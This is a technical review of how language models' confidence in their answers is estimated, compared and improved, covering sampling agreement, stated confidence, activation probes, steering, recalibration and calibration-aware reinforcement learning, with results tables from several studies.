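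To estimate semantic entropy, software samples several answers and uses a second model to check which of them mean the same thing. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, notes that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level measures, in both short answers and longer texts. The method also needs no retraining.

Semantic entropy measures the spread of a model's answers to a question, not the chance that a particular answer is right. Kapoor and colleagues therefore set the confidence in each answer to the share of samples with the same meaning. They drew ten samples per question, which takes ten times the computation of a single answer, plus up to 45 comparisons between pairs. Ten samples are still few enough that the most common answer may not be the model's most probable one. If the true probabilities are 0.6 for Paris and 0.4 for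 Lyon, Lyon will appear more often in about 17% of sets of ten samples, and the two will tie in another 20%.

This measure also depends on the temperature. At temperature 0, the samples would all be the same, apart from the rounding effects described earlier, so every answer would get a confidence of 1.

More samples would reduce the noise but would not help with an error that the model makes every time. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers to each trivia question and counted how many matched the original. All three matched in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Sonnet 5's eight. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.790 for Sonnet 5, well below that of stated confidence, and averaging the two measures brought no statistically reliable improvement. This is a crude version of the method, since three samples allow only four possible scores and answers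 were matched by text instead of meaning, but no way of grouping answers can detect an error that all the samples share.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.999 for a score based on ten samples from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The score counts how many samples match the answer key rather than each other, so computing it requires already knowing the answer. The result shows that the model tends to get the same questions right every time.

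### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This works through any interface and adds only a few tokens. The model generates the number as text, based on the question, any reasoning and the answer, rather than looking it up in a record of its past accuracy. The number can also change with the wording of the request.

Small models do badly at this on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer. The table shows their results for MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would get 10% right.

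| Model | Accuracy | ECE of token probability | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probability for every model, and it exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. It was still worse calibrated when models were asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. On the four easier tests, though, stated confidence was typically calibrated about as well as token probability, or better. Some models also failed to give a usable number. With one version of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for only 1 of 500 film reviews.

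Michael and colleagues found a different ranking in their appendix. For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, stated confidence was usually about as well calibrated as token probability, and often slightly better. Those models had reasoned before answering, which inflates token probabilities, whereas Karmakar and Chatterjee measured the probability of the first token of a direct answer. The results are therefore compatible. Which method is better depends on how difficult the questions are and whether the model reasons first.

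#### Hard and easy questions

In the main part of their study, Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models gave a confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people, called the hard-easy effect, since the 1970s.

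A model can be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones without being overconfident in general. For example, a model that gives 80% confidence for every question is overconfident by 25 points on a test where it gets 55% right and underconfident by 15 points on a test where it gets 95% right. A milder version of this pattern appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does.

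Comparisons between tests can't isolate the effect of difficulty, because a law exam differs from science trivia in many other ways. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, which repeats one kind of question at different levels of difficulty. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age, then asks it to guess their age at death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables supply the true probability for each guess, so the researchers can compare the model's stated confidence with that probability instead of with a single right or wrong outcome.

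For guesses that had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses that had to be within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Average confidence was lower on the harder one-year task, but still too high.

The five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six ordinary chat models. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) on LifeEval was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and their confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48. Claude Haiku 3 was the worst, with an average confidence of 79.8% and a score of 53.0%. The chat models gave a confidence that was a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. It isn't clear that reasoning caused the difference in calibration, since the two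 groups also differ in size and age.

Other studies also found that calibration is worse on harder tasks. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was larger on hard tasks than on standard ones for all 12 models. For the model listed as GPT, it rose from 11 to 37 percentage points, and Claude went from slight underconfidence to 20 points of overconfidence. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) measured an ECE of 0.07 for GPT-4o on TriviaQA, where it got 90% right, and 0.45 on the harder SimpleQA, where it got 35% right. A model's calibration figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the test was.

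Chhikara also tried showing the models four possible answers, one of them correct. GPT-4o's ECE on SimpleQA fell from 0.45 to 0.04. Much of this drop must be because the questions became easier, as accuracy rose from 35% to 73%. On TriviaQA, where accuracy was already high, ECE rose slightly. The method is of limited use outside a test, because nobody can guarantee that the options include the right answer.

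#### Models released in 2026

Newer models are often, but not always, better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives an ECE of 0.141 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.069 for its successor, Opus 4.6. GPT-5 had 0.067 in its standard setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 0.086. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation, had 0.344, worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.188. A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models.

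*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (September 2026) covers 19 language models. The median expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence across its labeling tasks was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. The other 16 models all had medians above 0.157.

In the same month, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reported much worse results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a question-answering agent. Almost all of its answers had a stated confidence of at least 90%. In one condition, 123 such answers had an average confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were correct. In a harder condition with buried evidence, the model gave five answers a confidence below 90%, and four of those were wrong. Low confidence was therefore informative but rare, and 22 of the model's 26 wrong answers in that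 condition had a confidence of at least 90%. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more. Because the tasks were different, these figures don't show which company's models are better calibrated.

The trivia results in Meyer and colleagues are the most favorable to stated confidence. Confidence given along with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Sonnet 5. The questions were easy for both models, which, as shown above, favors stated confidence.

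When a model makes so few errors, mistakes in the answer key also matter. Checking the answers by hand raised DeepSeek Flash's measured accuracy from 86% to 90.9%. For example, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was correct. Such mistakes make a model look overconfident when it gives a correct answer with high confidence.

Meyer and colleagues also kept the answers fixed and varied the wording of the prompt that asked for confidence. The stated confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Anyone who sets a threshold for stated confidence therefore also has to keep the prompt's wording fixed.

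### Classifiers trained on the model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the model's answer is correct. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers need a set of the model's answers that they have already graded to find the weights. Running the probe afterward takes almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's activations.

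Probes often detect information that stated confidence misses. On 1,000 trivia questions, Cacioli found that Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence 98% of the time, so its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554. The entropy of its first-token probabilities had a higher AUROC, 0.701. Probes scored between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and token, with the best result in the middle layers.

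Kapoor and colleagues got good results from probes on multiple-choice questions, but probes were not enough for free-text questions. For those, they fine-tuned the model to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the originals unchanged. Training on about 1,000 graded answers beat the untrained methods and worked almost as well as training on 20,000. Penalizing the model for drifting too far from its original predictions lowered the average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108.

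They then tested whether the classifier had learned to judge if an answer fits the question, or only which topics the model tends to get wrong. They trained another version on incorrect answers in place of the real ones but kept the original grades, so that only the questions could help predict the grades. This version did surprisingly well, about as well as a probe, but clearly worse than the one trained on the real answers. The classifier therefore seems to use both the topic and how well the answer fits the question.

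In a related experiment, Kapoor and colleagues found that a classifier built on Mistral 7B judged the answers of Llama-2 7B better than one built on Llama-2 7B itself. This casts doubt on the idea that a model has special access to its own reliability, and on the suggestion by Kadavath and colleagues that models are best at evaluating their own answers. If this result holds more widely, someone could estimate the confidence of a closed commercial model by training a classifier built on an open one.

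#### Why stated confidence misses the information

Miao and Ungar looked for the reason inside versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They had each model answer every question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained one probe to predict this share and another to predict the confidence the model states when asked only to rate its chances of answering correctly. Both probes worked. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the share of correct answers, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence.

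The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of activations. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the two probes in Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The directions are therefore nearly at right angles, so moving the activations in the direction that raises stated confidence barely changes the predicted accuracy.

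Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles, so the result means that these two directions are about as unrelated as chance would make them. The two quantities may still be related, because activations could tend to vary along both directions together. Miao and Ungar checked for this with groups of ten directions instead of one. The average angle between the groups was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as the 79 degrees between random groups.

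Miao and Ungar compared the direction in a model's activations that points from low to high confidence with the one that points from low to high accuracy. The similarity between the two was as high as +0.26 when the prompt asked the model only to rate its chances, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked it to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination," but the name may be misleading. Their prompt asks for the rating first, and they take the activations before the model has written anything, so the reversal must come from the instructions, not from written reasoning. It therefore doesn't contradict the good results of reasoning models on LifeEval.

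#### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar next tried to change the stated confidence directly. They asked each question with 11 different instructions, some of which led to high stated confidence and others to low. They then subtracted the average low-confidence activations from the average high-confidence ones to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations while Llama-3.1-8B rated its chances on mathematics problems raised the average stated confidence from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. This shows that the direction of the steering vector has a causal effect on stated confidence.

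Their full method has four steps:

1. The accuracy probe predicts the model's chance of solving the problem.
2. A correction fitted on other graded problems calibrates that prediction, which becomes the target.
3. The software looks up how strongly to steer in order to reach the target.
4. The model states its confidence 50 times with that amount of steering, and the average is the result.

| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE with steering |
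|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The error falls by a factor of 3 to 11 in these results, although the paper's text says 4 to 7. Either reduction is large, but it isn't clear how much the steering contributes, because the probe has already produced a calibrated estimate by the second step and the comparison does not include that estimate's ECE. A developer who only needs a number for software could use the probe's estimate directly and skip the 50 extra runs. Steering matters more if the confidence has to appear in the model's own text. The experiments also used small models and questions with checkable answers, so they don't show whether larger models behave the same way.

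Cacioli tried to improve the model's stated confidence by fine-tuning it on targets based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct. In the version planned in advance, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. That version used only questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence. A second version, designed after that result, included the other questions and reached 0.774, but it almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and the model's accuracy on trivia dropped from 57.2% to 49.7%.

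### Recalibration with graded answers

Any of these numbers can be corrected afterward if there are enough graded answers to show how far off it is. The best-known correction, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a temperature $T$, as a decoder does, but developers choose $T$ to fit the graded answers instead of to control randomness. For a single confidence $c$, the corrected value $c'$ satisfies

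$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The 200 answers in the first section had confidences of 0.90 and 0.60, with accuracies of 0.75 and 0.55. A temperature of 2 corrects both groups. For the first, the log-odds are $\ln 9$, or 2.20. Half of that is 1.10, which converts back to a confidence of 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.55 for the second. These are the corrected confidences in the first section's table, and they match the accuracies, so ECE falls to almost 0. AUROC stays the same.

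The single parameter in temperature scaling rarely corrects confidence perfectly. If a model is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, one temperature may not correct both errors. Temperature scaling also cannot change a confidence of exactly 1, because the log-odds are infinite. This matters for stated confidence, since models sometimes write "100%."

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each confidence with an observed accuracy, but never gives a higher confidence a lower corrected value. Suppose three equally large groups have confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and accuracies of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.55. The last two accuracies are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and assigns both 0.60. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same merging to draw reliability diagrams. Isotonic regression can correct any miscalibration in which accuracy never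 falls as confidence rises, and it can correct a confidence of 1. However, it needs more graded answers than temperature scaling does, and it creates ties, which can reduce discrimination.

Neither correction can make the original number better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence from 98.5% to 83% would bring it in line with the model's accuracy in that test, but it would not show a user which answers to check.

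Starting from a richer signal can therefore help. In Dixon's tests with two models, the grouped phrase probabilities described earlier did better than the numbers the models wrote out.

How well a correction works also depends on how closely the questions used to fit it resemble the ones users later ask. If a developer fits $T$ on easy questions and users ask hard ones, the hard-easy effect will make the corrected confidences too high.

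### How the methods compare

Kapoor and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons, testing every method on the same models and exam and applying temperature scaling to each. Agreement among samples was often well calibrated but discriminated very weakly. Stated confidence discriminated fairly well but was poorly calibrated, even after scaling. Fine-tuned classifiers did well on both measures. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the ranking doesn't fully hold for newer ones. For Sonnet 5, stated confidence did better than agreement on both measures.

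| Method | Calibration | Discrimination | Extra cost per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Varies widely by model; too high after written reasoning | Good for multiple choice, poor for free text | None | Token probabilities |
| Probability of "true" | Poor for free text unless recalibrated | Moderate | One short run | Token probabilities |
| Agreement among samples | Good in some tests, poor in others | Weak when the model repeats its errors | Several full answers and a comparison of their meanings | Text only |
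| Stated confidence | Often too high on hard questions | From near chance in a small model to above 0.9 in newer ones | A few tokens | Text only |
| Trained classifier | Good on questions similar to its training data | Usually the best on small open models | Very little for a probe, one more run for a fine-tuned model | Activations or model weights, and graded answers |

Stated confidence is the natural first choice for someone who can only use a chat window, because it takes far fewer queries than repeated sampling and did better in the one comparison with current models. If nearly every stated confidence is 95% or higher, repeated sampling may reveal some errors, though not those the model makes consistently. A company that runs an open model can do better by grading about 1,000 of the model's answers and training a classifier on them.

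## How training changes a model's calibration

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, people's preferences or rewards for correct answers. Base models tend to be well calibrated, but many assistants built from them are overconfident.

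### Why predicting text favors calibration

At each position in the training text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The training software then calculates a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the model to reduce it. This loss is the logarithmic score from the first section. Because that score is strictly proper, the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

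Suppose that texts about a coin toss continue with "heads" 80% of the time and "tails" 20% of the time. If the model gives "heads" a probability of $p$, its expected loss is

$$-0.8\ln p - 0.2\ln(1-p).$$

The expected loss is 0.59 at $p = 0.6$, 0.50 at $p = 0.8$ and 0.64 at $p = 0.95$. Training therefore calibrates the model to what people write, pushing it toward 0.8 even if the coin lands on heads only 60% of the time.

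No real model reaches the lowest possible loss, so this argument alone doesn't explain why real models are calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove that a model is still calibrated if no simple adjustment to its predictions would reduce the loss by much. For example, if a model has 70% confidence on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce the loss. An adjustment that simple should be easy to learn, so a well-trained model should already have learned it.

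*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this explanation from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. To become less confident that the capital of France is Paris, a model has to lower the probability of "Paris," "It is Paris" and every other wording of that answer, starting with the first token. It can do so only if it can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to end up saying Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect base models to be calibrated on questions where the models can predict their own answers. They have proved only part of this argument, but they tested it in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question and taking the share that gave the most common answer.

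Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave other answers. For example, if 30 of 50 samples give the correct answer, the confidence in it is only 0.6. The theory predicts that calibration can fail in this case, because a model that needs to work through a problem can't predict its answer beforehand.

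Image classifiers often train on the same kind of loss as language models, yet some are severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text and stop before it rises, whereas classifier developers care more about accuracy and often continue after the loss on unseen images starts to rise.

### Why a calibrated base model makes errors

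A calibrated model can still often be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training text contains none. Their paper extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or the answer "I don't know."

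The argument compares writing a valid text with recognizing one. Imagine a test in which half the texts are valid, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors, drawn at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can take this test by labeling a text valid if its probability exceeds $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

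$$\text{error rate when writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate when labeling} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta.$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid texts, and $\delta$ is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes texts that it labels valid and how often those texts occur in the source.

The proof considers the two kinds of labeling mistake separately:

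- **Errors labeled valid:** The model writes each of these with a probability above $1/|E|$, but each makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. They therefore add at least twice as much to the writing error rate as to the labeling error rate.
- **Valid texts labeled as errors:** If $\delta$ is 0, the model writes texts from below the threshold as often as they occur in the source. The valid texts there can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this probability, since each has at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be on errors.

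Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small because, if it were large, multiplying the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold by the same factor and rescaling would reduce the loss.

For example, suppose users ask about people whose birthdays the model never saw in training, and the source gives the right date 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time. A base model can learn the 90/10 split but not the dates, so it spreads the 90% evenly over 365 days. The model is calibrated, with $\delta$ equal to 0, but its error rate is 0.9 × 364/365, or 0.898. When used as a classifier, it labels every date an error, including the right one, which makes up 45% of the test. With two valid answers and 364 errors, the bound is 2 × 0.45 − 2/364 − 0, or 0.895.

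#### Facts that appear only once

How often a base model has to guess like this depends on how many facts are missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method devised by Alan Turing, in which the proportion of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, about 20% of later birthday questions should concern people whose birthdays are missing from the data, so the model should get at least about 20% of the questions wrong. The unavoidable errors are on the missing birthdays, since a model could memorize the ones that appear once.

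The exact bound is slightly weaker. With $N$ training examples, it is

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} \;-\; \frac{2}{|E|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta,$$

with a probability of at least 99%, where $|E|$ is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If $\delta$ is 0, a share of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least 18% with 100 million examples, but only about 8% with one million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to the share seen once, so nobody can improve the bound by much.

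The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that users' questions follow the same distribution as the data, that each fact has one wording, and that no pattern links one fact to another. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the data contain mistakes or when facts have several wordings. The assumption that no pattern links facts is plausible for birthdays but not for most knowledge, since a model can often infer a fact from related ones.

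The share of facts seen once also doesn't explain some well-known errors. Language models have often invented references, even though mentions of a publication usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models store such facts poorly. These errors are consistent with a lower bound, but the actual error rate can be far above it. Kalai and colleagues also cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the relationship between false statements, facts seen once and calibration.

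The result also doesn't apply in the same way to finished assistants, because post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues state in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, that such errors are inevitable only for base models.

### Matching text and matching accuracy

Kalai and colleagues write that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated." Here "calibrated" refers to $\delta$, the match between the model's output and the source of its training text, so the quotation does not mean that a good assistant should be overconfident.

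Suppose post-training changes the model in the birthday example so that it always answers "I don't know." It now makes no errors, but it is very poorly calibrated as measured by $\delta$. The model gives this answer with probability 1, whereas the source gives it 10% of the time, so $\delta$ is 0.9. The bound therefore falls just below zero and no longer implies any errors.

The assistant's confidence could still match its accuracy perfectly. If a user asked how likely it is that a stranger was born on September 10, the assistant could answer 1/365. The theory allows a model to avoid false statements and also state accurate confidence. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs confidence to match accuracy, so the rest of this section uses "calibration" to mean that match.

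### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know." A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading. They reviewed ten popular tests and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may give less credit for "I don't know" than for an answer with factual errors.

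Two OpenAI models were compared on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 difficult factual questions. For the second pair of rows, the models were told that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure.

| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
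| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When given only the question, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and overtook o4-mini in accuracy. Its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so only about one in ten of the extra answers was right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports a similar contrast, with 24% correct and 75% wrong for o4-mini against 22% correct and 26% wrong for the reasoning version of GPT-5-mini.

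If one point were deducted for each wrong answer, the question-only scores would be −56.2 points per 100 questions for o4-mini and −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. Kalai and colleagues recommend such penalties and want tests to state them in the question. They tried this idea on four models, as a later section describes.

These results show that accuracy scores favor guessing, but not that such scores caused o4-mini to guess. The two models differ in many ways, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which often abstained, while the same tests dominated public rankings. Guessing and overconfidence are also separate problems. A model could answer every question and correctly state that most of its answers have a 10% chance of being right. Grading only on accuracy does not reward correct confidence estimates, because the stated number doesn't affect the score.

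### How post-training affects confidence

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compares the model's calibration before and after post-training by plotting its confidence in multiple-choice answers against the share that were correct. The base model was well calibrated, but the version after reinforcement learning was noticeably less so.

Reinforcement learning has the model write answers, scores each with a reward, and makes high-reward answers more probable. Unlike the pretraining loss, the expected reward is not a proper score for the model's probabilities. Suppose a model's training supports a probability of 0.6 that the capital of France is Paris and 0.4 that it is Lyon, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1. As with the coin toss in the second section, always giving the likelier answer maximizes the expected reward, so the model's probability of answering Paris rises to 1 while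 that answer's chance of being right stays at 0.6. Real training doesn't always go that far, but *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that it can leave much of the probability on a single output.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that these reward models favored answers with high stated confidence, whatever their quality. It also found that language models overstated their confidence more after this training than before. Overconfidence in stated confidence can therefore have a different cause from overconfidence in token probabilities, because the training may reward high stated confidence directly.

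The chat format may add to the problem. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models tuned to follow instructions are overconfident when they assess their own answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which cites this work, reports that the models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. This is a particular concern for methods such as P(True), which show a model its own answer and ask whether it is correct.

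Researchers disagree about which step of post-training worsens calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, significantly worsened calibration, while reinforcement learning from human feedback worsened it little further. But when Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, the version tuned on examples was better calibrated than one that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

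The example answers may explain part of the disagreement. Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it should preserve calibration if the examples resemble the test questions. The 2023 study found that poorly distributed synthetic examples harmed calibration more. It also measured calibration differently from Nakkiran and colleagues, who used agreement among samples. Post-training doesn't always make calibration worse. In *Truth in Contrast*, discussed in the first section, instruction-tuned models had lower ECE than base models.

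#### Training models to reason

Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, where the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on a version of HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

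Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. ECE fell because accuracy rose, while the model's confidence stayed extreme. The final ECE equals both the share of wrong answers and the Brier score, and the AUROC was 0.50, which is exactly what we would see if the model stated 100% confidence in every answer. On six other tests, accuracy hardly changed and ECE worsened from 0.40 to 0.46.

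Other results are more favorable to reasoning. In the LifeEval experiments described earlier, reasoning models were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models, although the two groups differed in other ways. Damani and colleagues cite studies by Yoon et al. and Mei et al. in which reasoning models improved their calibration by thinking longer or reviewing their own reasoning. But Mei et al. also found that deeper reasoning could increase overconfidence, and Kirichenko et al. found that training models to reason often made them worse at abstaining. Reconsidering an answer can help, but rewarding only correctness doesn't teach a model to judge its confidence as it reconsiders.

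### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Developers can instead include confidence in the reward. Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, analyzes its uncertainty and states a confidence $q$. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

This is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence, the quantity that the Brier score averages. Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct. The expected reward is

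$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right].$$

The first section showed that the part in brackets equals $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The expected reward is therefore

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$. Stating the true probability is therefore the best choice for any answer, and it earns $p^2$ on average. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. In the earlier example, Paris earns an average of 0.36 with a stated confidence of 0.6 but only 0.20 with a confidence of 1, and Lyon earns 0.16 with a confidence of 0.4.

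Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the reward were only the negative squared error, "Paris" would earn −0.24 at best, while a certainly wrong answer, such as "Berlin," would earn 0 if the model stated a confidence of 0. The model could get a perfect score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating no confidence in them. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) avoids this by training only the confidence that the model states after answering, so the answers should stay about as accurate.

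Correctness plus a logarithmic score doesn't work either. With honest confidence, the expected reward for Paris would be

$$0.6 + 0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4 = -0.07,$$

which is again worse than 0 for "Berlin." Damani and colleagues prove that a suitable reward exists for any proper scoring rule whose penalties are bounded. The logarithmic score has no such bound.

#### Gains and losses

The table shows Damani and colleagues' results after training on HotpotQA. The last two columns are averages over six tests that the models had not trained on, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science. In the third row, the answers come from ordinary reinforcement learning, but the confidence comes from a separate classifier, which is a fine-tuned language model.

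| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tests | ECE on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On unfamiliar tests, it cut the error to less than half that of ordinary reinforcement learning and improved discrimination, raising the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.68. Its ECE on those tests was still large, at 0.21, so a user with new kinds of questions could not treat the stated confidence as the probability that an answer was correct.

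Training on mathematics problems gave more mixed results. RLCR reduced ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. On other subjects, it reduced ECE from 0.49 to 0.25, slightly below the best separate classifier's 0.27, but accuracy was 50.9%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

Another version was first trained to imitate 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by the model DeepSeek-R1. It had the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on other subjects, but its accuracy there fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the imitation stage made the model forget some of what it had learned.

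The model trained on HotpotQA also gave inconsistent confidences on unfamiliar tests. If only one of several answers can be right, the confidences in them should add up to at most 1. The sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar tests, though less than after ordinary reinforcement learning.

Damani and colleagues tested the reward and the written analysis of uncertainty separately to find out which produced the improvement. On HotpotQA, RLCR without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09, while ordinary reinforcement learning with the analysis had an ECE of 0.34. The reward therefore accounts for most of the gain. Leaving out the analysis also cuts the average output from 249 to 113 tokens.

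Later methods build on this reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* trains models to reason about a distribution over several possible answers instead of a single one. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps correctness minus squared error but also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. Some typed decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text, are also trained with rewards related to the Brier score (*Narrow Decision Models*, 2026).

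## What users are shown: hidden scores and confident wording

The company that runs a model decides which probabilities to share with developers, and app developers decide which of those to show users. By late 2026, some of the strongest models returned no token probabilities to outside developers. Chat users usually see no probabilities at all, so they have to judge the model's confidence from the wording of its answer.

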